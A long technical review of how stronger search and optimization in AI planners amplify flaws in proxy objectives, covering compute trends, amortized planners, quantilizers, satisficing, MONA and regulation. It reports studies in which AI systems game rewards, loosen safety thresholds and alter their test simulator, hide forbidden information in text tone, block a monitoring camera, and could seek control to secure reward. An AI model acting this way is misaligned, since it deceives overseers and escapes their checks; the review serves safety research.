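In one traffic simulation, a neural network controls cars joining a busy highway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Smaller networks merge their cars into the traffic, which slows the other drivers a little. Networks above a certain size stop their cars on the ramp indefinitely. This raises the average speed because the cars already on the highway, which are more numerous, no longer have to slow down, but it leaves the passengers on the ramp stuck.

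This is the best available example of a system being safer because it was weaker. Stopping earned more reward all along, but the smaller networks had not learned to do it. Testing them would have given little warning, because the true reward dropped abruptly at the threshold. Checking that the reward usually tracks the true goal would not have been enough either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, including some where the true reward fell.

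Network size differs from search budget, though, because a larger network can represent and learn behaviour that a smaller one cannot, whereas a bigger budget only lets a planner examine more plans. The number of failures also depends on how one measures capability and which reward one treats as "true". In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm when the reward underweighted smooth movement, but longer training did. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but raised costs, a trade-off many patients would call an improvement.

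### Objectives that leave things out

Several of these rewards fail because they omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions any omission eventually does harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, increasing one reduces another.

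One of their examples is a system that recommends videos or posts. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that they start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. The system maximizes only the first two. As it shifts resources towards them, all four may reach 5, which gives the highest possible total of 20. But the sum of the first two can still rise, so the system continues until they each reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

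The general theorem assumes that, for every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Fully optimizing any fixed objective that omits an attribute then pushes total value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can get bad enough. These sets are typically closed and bounded because of diminishing returns, meaning that the more there is of an attribute, the less people gain from the resources needed to add to it. If the set for some level is not closed and bounded, at least one incomplete objective avoids the guaranteed loss.

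The theorem describes the end point of optimization but not how quickly optimization gets there, so an operator can't use it to judge whether 9,000 plans are too many. It also assumes that the attributes the objective mentions and those it omits draw on the same resources. That is sometimes false for a robot arm, which can usually put a cup on a shelf without making anyone less safe, but it becomes true when the quickest route passes through where someone's hand is resting. The model also assumes that nobody changes the objective along the way.

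*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting information. It studies agents that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that tests its code. These changes do more damage than an incompetent agent could easily do.

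Marklund and colleagues prove that a very capable agent acts safely only if its objective contains enough information about what people want. In their simplest model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and each is attainable with some small probability. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable. The objective must then contain at least 2.3 million bits for the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time. That is about 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. But they argue that the real requirement is prohibitive, because an outcome is a long history of events that might take terabytes to specify, and any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable.

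The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In an extension, outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but learning one group's value still gives no information about the others. The argument depends heavily on this premise, which people who think that learned objectives generalize well will reject.

### Reasons to expect less damage

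Many flawed proxies work well over the range in which people use them. In 59 of the 65 combinations that Gui and colleagues tested, the top-scoring answers were at least as good as average, and four of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards did no harm in larger networks. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N can keep improving even with a heavy-tailed score, as long as correct answers dominate among the very highest scores.

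Learned objectives also get better over time. If developers train larger reward models on more comparisons while planners get stronger, the peak may keep moving out of reach. This argument is convincing for objectives that people can teach by example, though the rule from Aouad and colleagues implies that the number of labels must grow about as fast as the number of candidates. It doesn't apply to an objective that no one is improving. For example, the planning cost in V-JEPA 2-AC is the distance to a photograph, and more robot video would not add a term for the hand on the table.

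The damage also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. If no plan's score differs from its true value by more than ε, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan available, however long the search runs. A cost function that gets the cup's position slightly wrong therefore does little damage, but one that leaves out injuries can do a lot, because its largest error is as big as the harm from the worst injury the arm could cause.

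A safety check reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that discard answers a learned filter flags as unsafe, then pick the highest-scoring one left. The filter wrongly passes a few unsafe answers, and if those tend to score well, a larger search will choose them more often. The same could happen to LeCun's guardrail objectives if they relied on learned judgements.

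### If the search budget rises a hundredfold

For best-of-N, a hundredfold increase in candidates adds about 4.6 to the KL divergence whatever the starting number, but the effect on the true score depends on that number. With the illustrative values above and β at 0.2, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the true score by 0.35, while going from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers it by 0.11. An operator who saw the first increase raise the score would have no reason to expect the second to lower it.

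Rare flaws are harder to foresee. Gui and colleagues prove a rule which implies that a flaw confined to the top thousandth of scores can affect at most 3 percent of choices at N = 32, the largest budget in their 65 comparisons, but up to 96 percent at N = 3,200. A test at N = 32 would probably miss such a flaw.

These figures may understate the change for CEM, because its repeated rounds select more strongly than best-of-N does. But for most current planners that use learned world models, a search budget a hundred times larger may make little difference until someone improves the world model or gives the planner nearer targets.

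None of these studies measured how a latent planner with a wrong goal behaves as its search budget grows. A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could place a glass near the route of a simulated arm, give the arm a planning cost that ignores the glass, and count breakages as the budget rises from 100 plans to 10,000. Running the search once with the exact simulator and once with a learned model would separate the effect of the wrong goal from that of wrong predictions. The result is hard to guess. Breakages should rise with the budget if the best-scoring route goes through the glass, but stay about the same if knocking it over brings the arm no closer to its goal.

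## How quickly is the cost of strong planning falling?

A planner with a time limit can search harder only if it scores each candidate faster. Four things are making this possible: faster chips, world models that need less compute, search procedures that avoid repeated work, and networks that have learned to propose good plans without a search. The world's total AI computing capacity grows by a factor of two to five a year, depending on the measure, but this adds little to the compute available for any single decision. The other improvements come irregularly. In one case, switching to a different world model cut planning time by a factor of 75.

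### Total capacity and the compute behind one decision

The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short statistical reports from a research group that tracks the industry. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. A November entry estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Newer chips evidently run agents better than their nominal computing power suggests.

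Much of this growth comes from buying more chips. Broadcom makes AI chips called TPUs for Google. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the total computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, so the average chip was only about 20 percent more powerful.

A planner choosing one action can use only the chips it is connected to, and CEM can't spread all of its work across them. It can score the 300 candidates of one round in parallel, but it has to finish the round before it can choose where to sample next. Each prediction within a rollout also usually depends on the one before, so with 30 rounds and five predictions per rollout, 150 calls to the world model must run one after another. Adding chips lets CEM score more candidates per round but doesn't let it run more rounds per second.

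The price of computing power has fallen much faster for some chips than for others. Epoch AI's chip database, with estimates from January 2026, puts Nvidia's A100 at $12,000 and its faster successor, the H100, at $25,000. Matching the computing power of one H100 would take about $38,000 worth of A100s, so the newer chip cut the price of computing power by a factor of 1.5. The same amount of computing power cost about $24,000 with Google's TPU v4 and $4,400 with its v6e, a drop by a factor of 5.6. These figures leave out electricity and the rest of the machine.

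Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance with language models has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This is far faster than better chips alone could explain, so most of the fall must come from better models and software.

A mobile robot may have to plan on the computer it carries. *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed three world models on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. Each plan used the common CEM setting of 9,000 candidates.

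| World model | Time per plan | Power above idle | Energy per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.15 seconds | 42 watts | 6 joules |
| DINO-WM | 18.8 seconds | 82 watts | 1,500 joules |
| JEPA-WM | 28.0 seconds | 72 watts | 2,000 joules |

The times cover only the world model's predictions, which ran in a fast low-precision format. A robot with this computer and the smallest model could still run a full search about six times a second. The table shows that the choice of world model can matter more than years of progress in chips, but it covers only one generation of hardware, which is too little to measure how fast robot computers are improving.

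### Cheaper world models

The first large reduction in planning compute came from predicting compact representations instead of pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to choose an action, while a planner using the video-generating model Cosmos took about 4 minutes. The Cosmos planner also scored only a tenth as many plans, so the gap in time per plan is even wider.

The second saving came from making the representation smaller. DINO-WM describes each frame with a grid of 256 patches, while LeWorldModel uses a single list of 192 numbers. Hu and colleagues measured planning time on one Nvidia A100 with 9,000 candidates for each model. DINO-WM took 91 seconds per plan and LeWorldModel took 1.2, a 75-fold difference between models published about 16 months apart. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase only 3.4-fold over the same period.

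The smaller model, LeWorldModel, seems to give up little in performance. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) reports average success on four tasks of 85.8 percent for LeWorldModel and 84.8 percent for DINO-WM. But the distances LeWorldModel uses to score plans are often a poorer guide to the real state of the scene. On Push-T, Hu and colleagues found that the rank correlation between distances in the model's representation and physical distances was 0.70 for DINO-WM and 0.13 for LeWorldModel. DINO-WM also did better on three of the other four tasks. A system that switches to the smaller model can therefore search much harder, but with a less reliable score.

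### Searching with less repeated work

Gao and Xu trained Fast-LeWM, a version of LeWorldModel that predicts the result of the first action, the first two actions, the first three and so on in parallel instead of one after another. Each prediction starts from the real current frame, so an error in one does not carry over to the next. Average success on the four tasks rose to 90.5 percent.

The prediction step became 4.8 times faster, but the whole search became only 2.1 times faster, falling from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds in the tested setup. Other work, such as encoding images and handling data, takes about 12 of those 16 seconds, so even instant prediction would have made the original search less than three times faster.

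Another method reuses stored results. The candidates in one CEM round are variations on the same plan, so the world model does similar arithmetic for all of them. Zhu and colleagues designed a chip that stores the results for a few reference candidates and calculates only the differences for the rest:

y = y_ref + (x − x_ref) · W

Here x is the input to one layer of the network, y is the output and W is the layer's weights. The values x_ref and y_ref are the input and output for a reference candidate. If an input is 87 and the reference is 85, the chip processes the difference of 2, which has a single 1 in binary, instead of 87, which has five. The planner also draws its candidates in clusters, which makes the differences smaller.

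In simulations, the chip was 1.28 to 1.80 times faster than a conventional design of the same size and used 38 to 52 percent less energy. The clustering did not significantly change success on any task. These gains are useful but much smaller than those from a world model that needs less compute.

### Networks that replace the search

An amortized planner does little or no search. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (May 2026) tested one on LeWorldModel's four standard tasks in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*. Their network has about 1.5 million parameters. It takes the encoded current frame, the encoded goal and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. To train it, they took a frame from a recorded demonstration, treated a frame up to 50 steps later as the goal, and taught the network to output the action the demonstrator had taken. Training took about 20 minutes per task on one graphics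 card.

| Task (200 episodes) | Success, trained network | Success, CEM with 9,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100% | 84% |
| Push-T | 84% | 83% |
| Cube | 99% | 67% |
| Reacher | 100% | 70% |

The network chose actions 104 to 130 times faster than CEM. Whole episodes ran only about 40 times faster in TwoRoom and 8 or 9 times faster in Reacher, presumably because the simulator takes the same time with either planner. Nguyen and colleagues tried CEM with 60 to 30,000 candidates per decision, but more search did not close the gap in success rates except on Push-T, where CEM beat the network by reaching 90 percent.

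The comparison favours the network in that it received a new frame before every action, whereas CEM carried out 25 actions before receiving another. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from correcting mistakes sooner. The network's success rate in Push-T also fell from 94 percent for goals 5 steps away to 70 percent for goals 50 steps away.

*Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose world model and action network were trained together. At each decision, the network proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, and the network proposes the next action from there, until the system has a single five-step plan. Planning this way was 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than LeWorldModel with search. The system's average success rate over four tasks and four goal distances was 87 percent, compared with 71 percent for LeWorldModel. But on Reacher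 with the nearest goals, it succeeded in only 48 percent of episodes, while PLDM, another world model that plans by search, reached 70 percent.

A third design learns how to improve a plan. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, call theirs RP1. It works as follows:

1. Start with a plan in which every action is zero.
2. Run the plan through the world model.
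3. Use a second network, the critic, to estimate how many steps would remain to the goal, and calculate how that estimate would change if each action changed.
4. Give the plan, the estimate and those slopes to the planner network, which outputs a revised plan.
5. Repeat a few times and return the last plan.

The planner network learns by trying revisions inside the world model, and training reinforces those that lower the critic's estimate. RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision, while CEM uses 9,000. With LeWorldModel on Cube, RP1 succeeded in 93 percent of episodes, compared with 80 percent for CEM using the same critic. Doing nothing succeeds in 56 percent of episodes on this task, so RP1 solved a much larger share than CEM of the episodes that required any planning.

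RP1 used a thousandth as many rollouts as CEM but was only 13 times faster, because a graphics card can score many of CEM's candidates at once. When 50 planners shared the card, RP1 was 67 times faster.

| Source of growth | Example | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computing power added worldwide each quarter | 2.5 times a year |
| Hardware | Worldwide capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times in one year |
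| Cheaper world model | LeWorldModel instead of DINO-WM | 75 times |
| Faster search | Parallel prediction | 2.1 times |
| Faster search | Stored reference candidates (simulated chip) | 1.3 to 1.8 times |
| Amortized planner | Nguyen and colleagues' network instead of CEM | 104 to 130 times per decision |
| Amortized planner | RP1 instead of CEM | 13 times alone, 67 times with 50 planners |

Multiplying these gains together would exaggerate the total. For example, a neural network that replaces the search doesn't benefit from a faster version of that search, and a robot can't use the growth in the world's data centres unless it plans over an internet connection.

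### A planner with one second to decide

A robot with one second to choose a plan could score about 99 candidates with DINO-WM and about 7,400 with LeWorldModel, at the speeds Hu and colleagues measured on an A100. This assumes that planning time is proportional to the number of candidates.

If one random plan in a million is harmful, as in the earlier example, the N-times limit for best-of-N sampling gives the figures below.

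| | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored in one second | 99 | 7,400 |
| Average best score, in standard deviations | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Limit on the chance of a harmful plan | 0.01% | 0.74% |
| Average time between harmful plans at that limit, with one decision a second | 2.8 hours | 2¼ minutes |

The average best score rises by about half, while the limit on harm rises 75-fold. The last row is a worst case in which harmful plans outscore all the others.

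The speedup would also let the planner use CEM, a stronger method. Dividing 99 candidates among thirty rounds of CEM would leave only about three per round, too few to be much use. With 7,400 candidates, each round would have about 247, close to the usual 300. The limit no longer applies once CEM starts sampling near its best plans.

The robot computer that Zhu and colleagues tested can evaluate about 480 candidates per second with DINO-WM and 61,000 with LeWorldModel. At those counts, the best-of-N limits would be 0.05 percent and 6 percent. The same small world model evaluates eight times as many candidates on this computer as on the A100, probably because the number format is faster and the software is better tuned.

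A one-second planner could benefit from evaluating more candidates. Using LeWorldModel and an improved version of CEM, Hu and colleagues found that increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 9,000 raised success from 54 to 86 percent on Push-T and from 78 to 91 percent in TwoRoom. Success had already reached 81 percent on Push-T and 93 percent in TwoRoom with 2,000 candidates, so another 75-fold speedup would probably add little on these tasks.

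### Latency, energy and diminishing returns

Time and energy both limit the search. On a Jetson Thor computer, a search of 900,000 candidates with LeWorldModel would take about 15 seconds. To finish it in one second, a robot would need about 15 of these computers, which would draw more than 600 watts, a heavy load for a battery-powered machine. A planner in a data centre has more power available, but it still has to finish each round before starting the next.

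The benefits of extra search also grow slowly. If a planner's budget doubled every nine months, in line with global capacity, best-of-N would gain one bit of selection with each doubling. At that rate (2.5 times a year), going from 10,000 candidates to a million would take about five years and would raise the average best score by only one standard deviation. On many tasks, the real outcome would not improve at all.

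Diminishing returns make buying more search less attractive, but they don't slow the growth of the worst case. Over those five years, the upper limit on the chance of choosing a harmful plan would rise a hundredfold, or to 100 percent if it reached that first. An operator whose new computer provides extra candidates at almost no added cost might use them even for a very small gain.

### Search that happens before deployment

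These limits apply to search at the moment of decision. Developers can also search during training, when nobody is waiting for an answer, and teach a network to output the results. AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches this way. The energy used for that search is then spread over every later run of the network.

This matters more for the safety argument than any speedup, because it breaks the link between the search budget and the strength of optimization. Suppose developers draw 100 random plans for each situation, keep the best one and train a network to imitate the winners. If the imitation is perfect, the network can be up to 100 times as likely as random sampling to propose a given harmful plan. They can then draw 100 plans from the network, keep the best and train it again. After k rounds with N candidates each,

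P(the network proposes the plan) ≤ Nᵏ × P(a random draw is the plan)

With 100 candidates and three rounds, the factor is a million. A plan that was one in a million among random plans could become the network's usual output. The finished system might propose a single plan without searching, yet its plans would reflect up to 20 bits of selection. Someone who checked only its search budget would conclude that it optimizes very weakly.

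The N-times limit still holds for such a system, but its baseline is now the chance that the network proposes a harmful plan. Engineers can't infer that chance from random plans, so they have to measure it on the network. Sampling is fast. The network that Nguyen and colleagues trained takes 0.71 milliseconds per action, so it could produce three million actions in about 36 minutes. Judging whether those actions are harmful, across enough different situations, would take far longer.

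RP1, which tries only 9 plans per decision, is the clearest evidence that a planner can exploit flaws in its world model with very little search. Sommer and Schilling found that in some of its failures on Cube, the arm missed the cube but LeWorldModel predicted that the grasp would attach it. RP1 had learned to use this error. Retraining the world model on the failures and then retraining the planner raised success from 93 to 95 percent with LeWorldModel and from 85 to 93 percent with PLDM, but did not fully remove the problem.

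But not all amortized planners optimize this strongly. Nguyen and colleagues trained their network to imitate demonstrators, without using a planning cost, so training did little to steer it toward harmful plans that the demonstrators never used.

*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches in a planner that works at several time scales. It trained networks to lower the predicted cost while staying close to recorded behaviour. On Push-T, the network's plans had a much worse predicted cost than those from gradient search (73.7 against 16.9), but succeeded slightly more often (in 48 percent of episodes against 42). On long tasks, the system completed episodes 9.6 to 18.8 times faster than gradient search.

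A network that proposes one plan in a single pass also gets no stronger on a faster computer, unlike CEM with a time limit. Its strength changes only when someone retrains it or adds a search on top. RP1 needs retraining for every new world model and goal distance, so it is harder to repurpose than an ordinary search. To judge how strongly an amortized planner optimizes, an outside tester would have to know what its developers trained it on and how much search the training used.

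## Can weak search be kept weak on purpose?

A robot that searches weakly because its computer is slow will search more strongly once someone installs a faster one. A designed limit is a rule that still holds on the faster computer. The simplest is a cap on the number of plans the system considers, which limits the harm from best-of-N sampling but not from the cross-entropy method or gradient descent. An operator can also raise the cap by changing one number. Other designs limit how strongly a system selects among plans, however fast its computer is, and some researchers want governments to impose limits.

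### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a baseline, which is a distribution of ordinary actions such as those a person might take. It ranks these actions by predicted score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For a robot planner with q set to 0.01, the procedure could be:

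1. Draw 10,000 plans from the baseline.
2. Score each one with the world model.
3. Keep the best 100.
4. Carry out one of those 100, chosen at random.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that this limits the harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the baseline and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the top fraction have a Q of zero. The actions in the top fraction have a total baseline probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total one. An action on the boundary may get less. For every action, therefore,

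Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the harm h(a) that each action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline

as long as no harm counts as negative. With q at 0.01, the factor is 100. If ordinary plans do one cent of damage on average, the quantilizer's plans do at most a dollar's worth. If one ordinary plan in a million injures someone, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's plans does.

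The factor stays at 100 no matter how many plans the system draws. The table compares this with keeping only the single best plan, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that one in a million plans in the baseline is harmful.

| Plans drawn | Average score, best plan | Limit on harm, best plan | Average score, random plan from the top 1% | Limit on harm, random plan from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
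| 100 | 2.51 | 0.01% | 2.51 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1% | 2.66 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 100% | 2.67 | 0.01% |

Using the quantilizer with 10,000 plans lowers the predicted score by about 1.2 standard deviations and makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit gives a higher predicted score. Faster hardware doesn't change q, but an operator can.

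The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where the pick is very probably safe. It also raises the problem of how to estimate the baseline's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. At one decision a second, keeping harmful plans about four months apart on average would require a baseline that is harmful only once in a billion plans, which is very hard to verify. A quantilizer also can't choose an action that the baseline never includes, however good.

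MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The 1/q factor applies to each decision, so it compounds when harm requires a particular series of moves. With q at 0.01, three separate choices can make one series of three moves a million times as likely. Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at 100, but only for the period the plans cover.

The proof also fails if actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Ordinary behaviour might then look safe on average only because the benefits and harms cancel out, and a quantilizer could select the harmful actions. Carey shows that if both are unbounded, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee.

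Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using recordings of people as the baseline. In pinball, for example, a system trained to maximise the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers outperformed the maximisers on the true reward in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 was much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. One likely reason for the weak pinball result is that the top 1 percent of 380 recorded games is about four games, which is very little for a network to learn from.

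### Aiming for a target

A system can also aim for a set amount instead of the maximum. SatisfIA, a research project, studies agents that aim to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen value. This differs from requiring "at least" that value, which a maximiser would also satisfy.

In one of the project's examples, an agent can buy one or two packs of three apples. A maximiser always buys six apples. An agent with a target of four can buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3, which averages four. In general, the agent first works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect. If its world model is correct, it can meet any target between them on average.

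An agent can meet its target and still be unsafe. For example, an agent told to restore the global average temperature could meet its target on average by randomly choosing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's method avoids this by mixing more moderate actions at each step. Many plans usually meet a target, so the designers can also add rules for choosing among them, such as preferring plans that change the world less.

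The designer's target sets the limit, so the system gives up anything it could have achieved beyond it. More compute helps the agent hit the target more accurately but gives it no reason to go further. However, this protection depends on a target well short of the extreme. The robot arm's planner already has a target of zero distance from the goal photograph, which is the lowest distance possible. Accepting any plan that ends close enough would give the planner some choice of plans, but it would still need a separate rule to prefer those that avoid someone's hand.

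SatisfIA also requires people to write the decision rule by hand, so that its properties are known in advance. This rules out amortized planners, whose decision rules come from training.

### Penalties for unusual plans

Instead of setting a strict limit, designers can penalise plans that differ from ordinary behaviour. Liu and colleagues used such a penalty to keep their maze robot near proposed plans. Many language-model developers also penalise divergence from the original model.

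A penalty on unusual plans lowers their scores but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a plan loses λ times the natural logarithm of how much rarer it is than a typical plan. With λ at 1, a plan 10,000 times rarer loses 9.2 points. If the world model's score for that plan is 20 points too high, the plan still wins. More search makes the planner more likely to find such a plan, so extra compute can weaken the protection even if λ stays the same. Carey proves that when actions vary continuously, a system that picks the action with the highest score, where the score combines estimated value with this kind of penalty, can do unlimited harm in the worst case.

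Choosing plans at random, with more weight on higher scores, does limit how much more likely any plan can become. If each plan's baseline probability is multiplied by exp(score/λ) and the results are rescaled to sum to one, no plan becomes more than exp(R/λ) times as likely as it was, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. With a gap of 10 points, the factor is about 150 for a λ of 2 and about 22,000 for a λ of 1. Unlike the quantilizer's factor, this one depends on the range of the scores, which designers may not know for a learned world model.

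### Short horizons with human approval

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a system for everything that follows from an action, so the system can learn a series of steps that look harmless separately but together cheat the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to learn such a series. Their method, from Google DeepMind, trains the system to maximise only the immediate reward plus an approval score:

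ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA, at each step t: r_t + approval_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t. An overseer sets the approval score by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

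A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When trained with MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

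In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The shortest training horizon prevented this, and longer horizons made it more likely. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports published results in which a neural-network version of the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

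The protection requires the overseer to base the approval score on whether a step looks good in advance, rather than on how it turned out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results, by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision. The cheating came back, because the system learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model.

Training with MONA rules out any strategy that the overseer can't appreciate. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, experts at first thought one of the program's best moves was a blunder, and a system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems don't need the method yet.

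More training doesn't restore the incentive to cheat over several steps, but it can strengthen cheating within one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers or persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may become difficult with very capable systems.

Human approval is also expensive, so Heath replaced it with trained networks. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of episodes, compared with 99.9 percent for perfect approval. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task may fail to cheat only because it fails at most things, and it might start cheating with longer training. The result therefore can't show whether learned approval is safe.

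People could similarly approve nearby subgoals for a robot planner that searches only a few steps ahead. This limit might reduce performance only slightly. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a short search with subgoals from an expert succeeded more often than a long search without them. But someone would have to supply or check each subgoal, and a short movement can still injure a person.

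### Limits set by law

All these designs depend on the developer wanting to use them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a proposal in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers shouldn't be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They are especially concerned about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such an agent tries to maximise its reward and people can withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to take control away from them.

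They reject the usual alternative of testing each system first, because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the research centre where Cohen worked, argues that testing whether a system would escape human control may require giving it a chance to do so.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a much broader reason to limit optimization. The point at which optimization starts to do harm depends on how the errors in the objective are distributed. Measuring that distribution would require an exact statement of what people want, which nobody has. Developers therefore can't locate the point in advance and should stop well before it might come. The paper suggests ending training early or restricting model size.

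The argument supports having a limit but doesn't show how to choose one. If nobody can locate the breaking point, a limit may be too loose to help or much stricter than necessary. The quantilizer's bound partly avoids this problem, because it holds for any distribution of errors and requires only an estimate of how much harm ordinary behaviour does. Limits on training also don't restrict the search that happens after training.

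The same gap exists in law. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, quotes Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which counts a general-purpose model as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later repealed, also centred on training compute. According to Osogami, training compute is also the only specific test that Cohen and colleagues offer for deciding whether a planning agent is dangerous.

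A threshold of this kind would not cover today's robot planners. Osogami cites a common estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per training token. At that rate, the 300-million-parameter predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC would need more than five quadrillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, hundreds of times as many as the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1, a large language model. If Ruiloba Portilla's rough estimate is right, a language model just under the threshold could also match one well above it by reasoning for longer.

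Counting run-time compute as well seems the obvious remedy, but Osogami sees four problems:

- Researchers know much less about how run-time compute affects ability, and the effect varies with the task and the model.
- Many people can run the same system separately. If 100 operators each keep the best of 100 random plans, the chance that at least one gets a harmful plan has the same limit as for one operator who draws 10,000.
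- It is unclear where one run ends, because a system can store results and use them later.
- A system that learns from its own searches can later reach the same answers with little computation.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions a system may take in a row before a person steps in. Developers would declare which actions the system can take, how many it may take without supervision, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. Regulators could allow sequences of length T once they had enough evidence that all sequences of length T − 1 carry very low risk.

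This limits how far a bad plan can go, but not how hard the system searches for it. V-JEPA 2-AC scores 8,000 plans before its first movement, and a limit applied only to actions in the outside world would not cover any of that search. The evidence would also be hard to collect. Ten possible actions give a million sequences of six actions and ten million of seven, so a good record at one length leaves most longer sequences untested.

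### Getting around the limits

Competition gives developers a reason to search harder than their rivals, but the strength of that reason depends on the task. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that when true quality follows a bell curve, generating more answers improves the best one only slowly, even if a perfect judge picks it. On many robot tasks the extra search gains nothing, so a company would lose little by capping it. But in a direct contest, small gains can decide nearly every result, as in the random-number model of Hex. Voluntary limits are therefore least likely to last in fields such as trading or warfare, where systems compete directly. In those fields, a limit would probably have to apply to all competitors.

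Openly released models are harder to control. Anyone who downloads one can run it with a larger search budget or delete the line of code that sets q. A developer can prepare for this by testing the model before release at the largest search budget outsiders could afford. AISI's cybersecurity results show how much a test with a small budget can miss. MONA's limit is more durable because it affects what the network learned, so copies keep it. But someone with a copy can still retrain it or add a search on top.

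Training can also undo a limit without anyone breaking the rule. If a developer trains a network to imitate a quantilizer's choices and uses that network as the new baseline, each round stays within the limit, but the factors by which the rounds can raise a plan's probability multiply, as they do with repeated best-of-N training. Always measuring q against the original baseline would prevent this. The developer can check this if both the network and the original baseline give a probability for each plan, but an outside tester who has only the finished network can't, because the check requires the original baseline.
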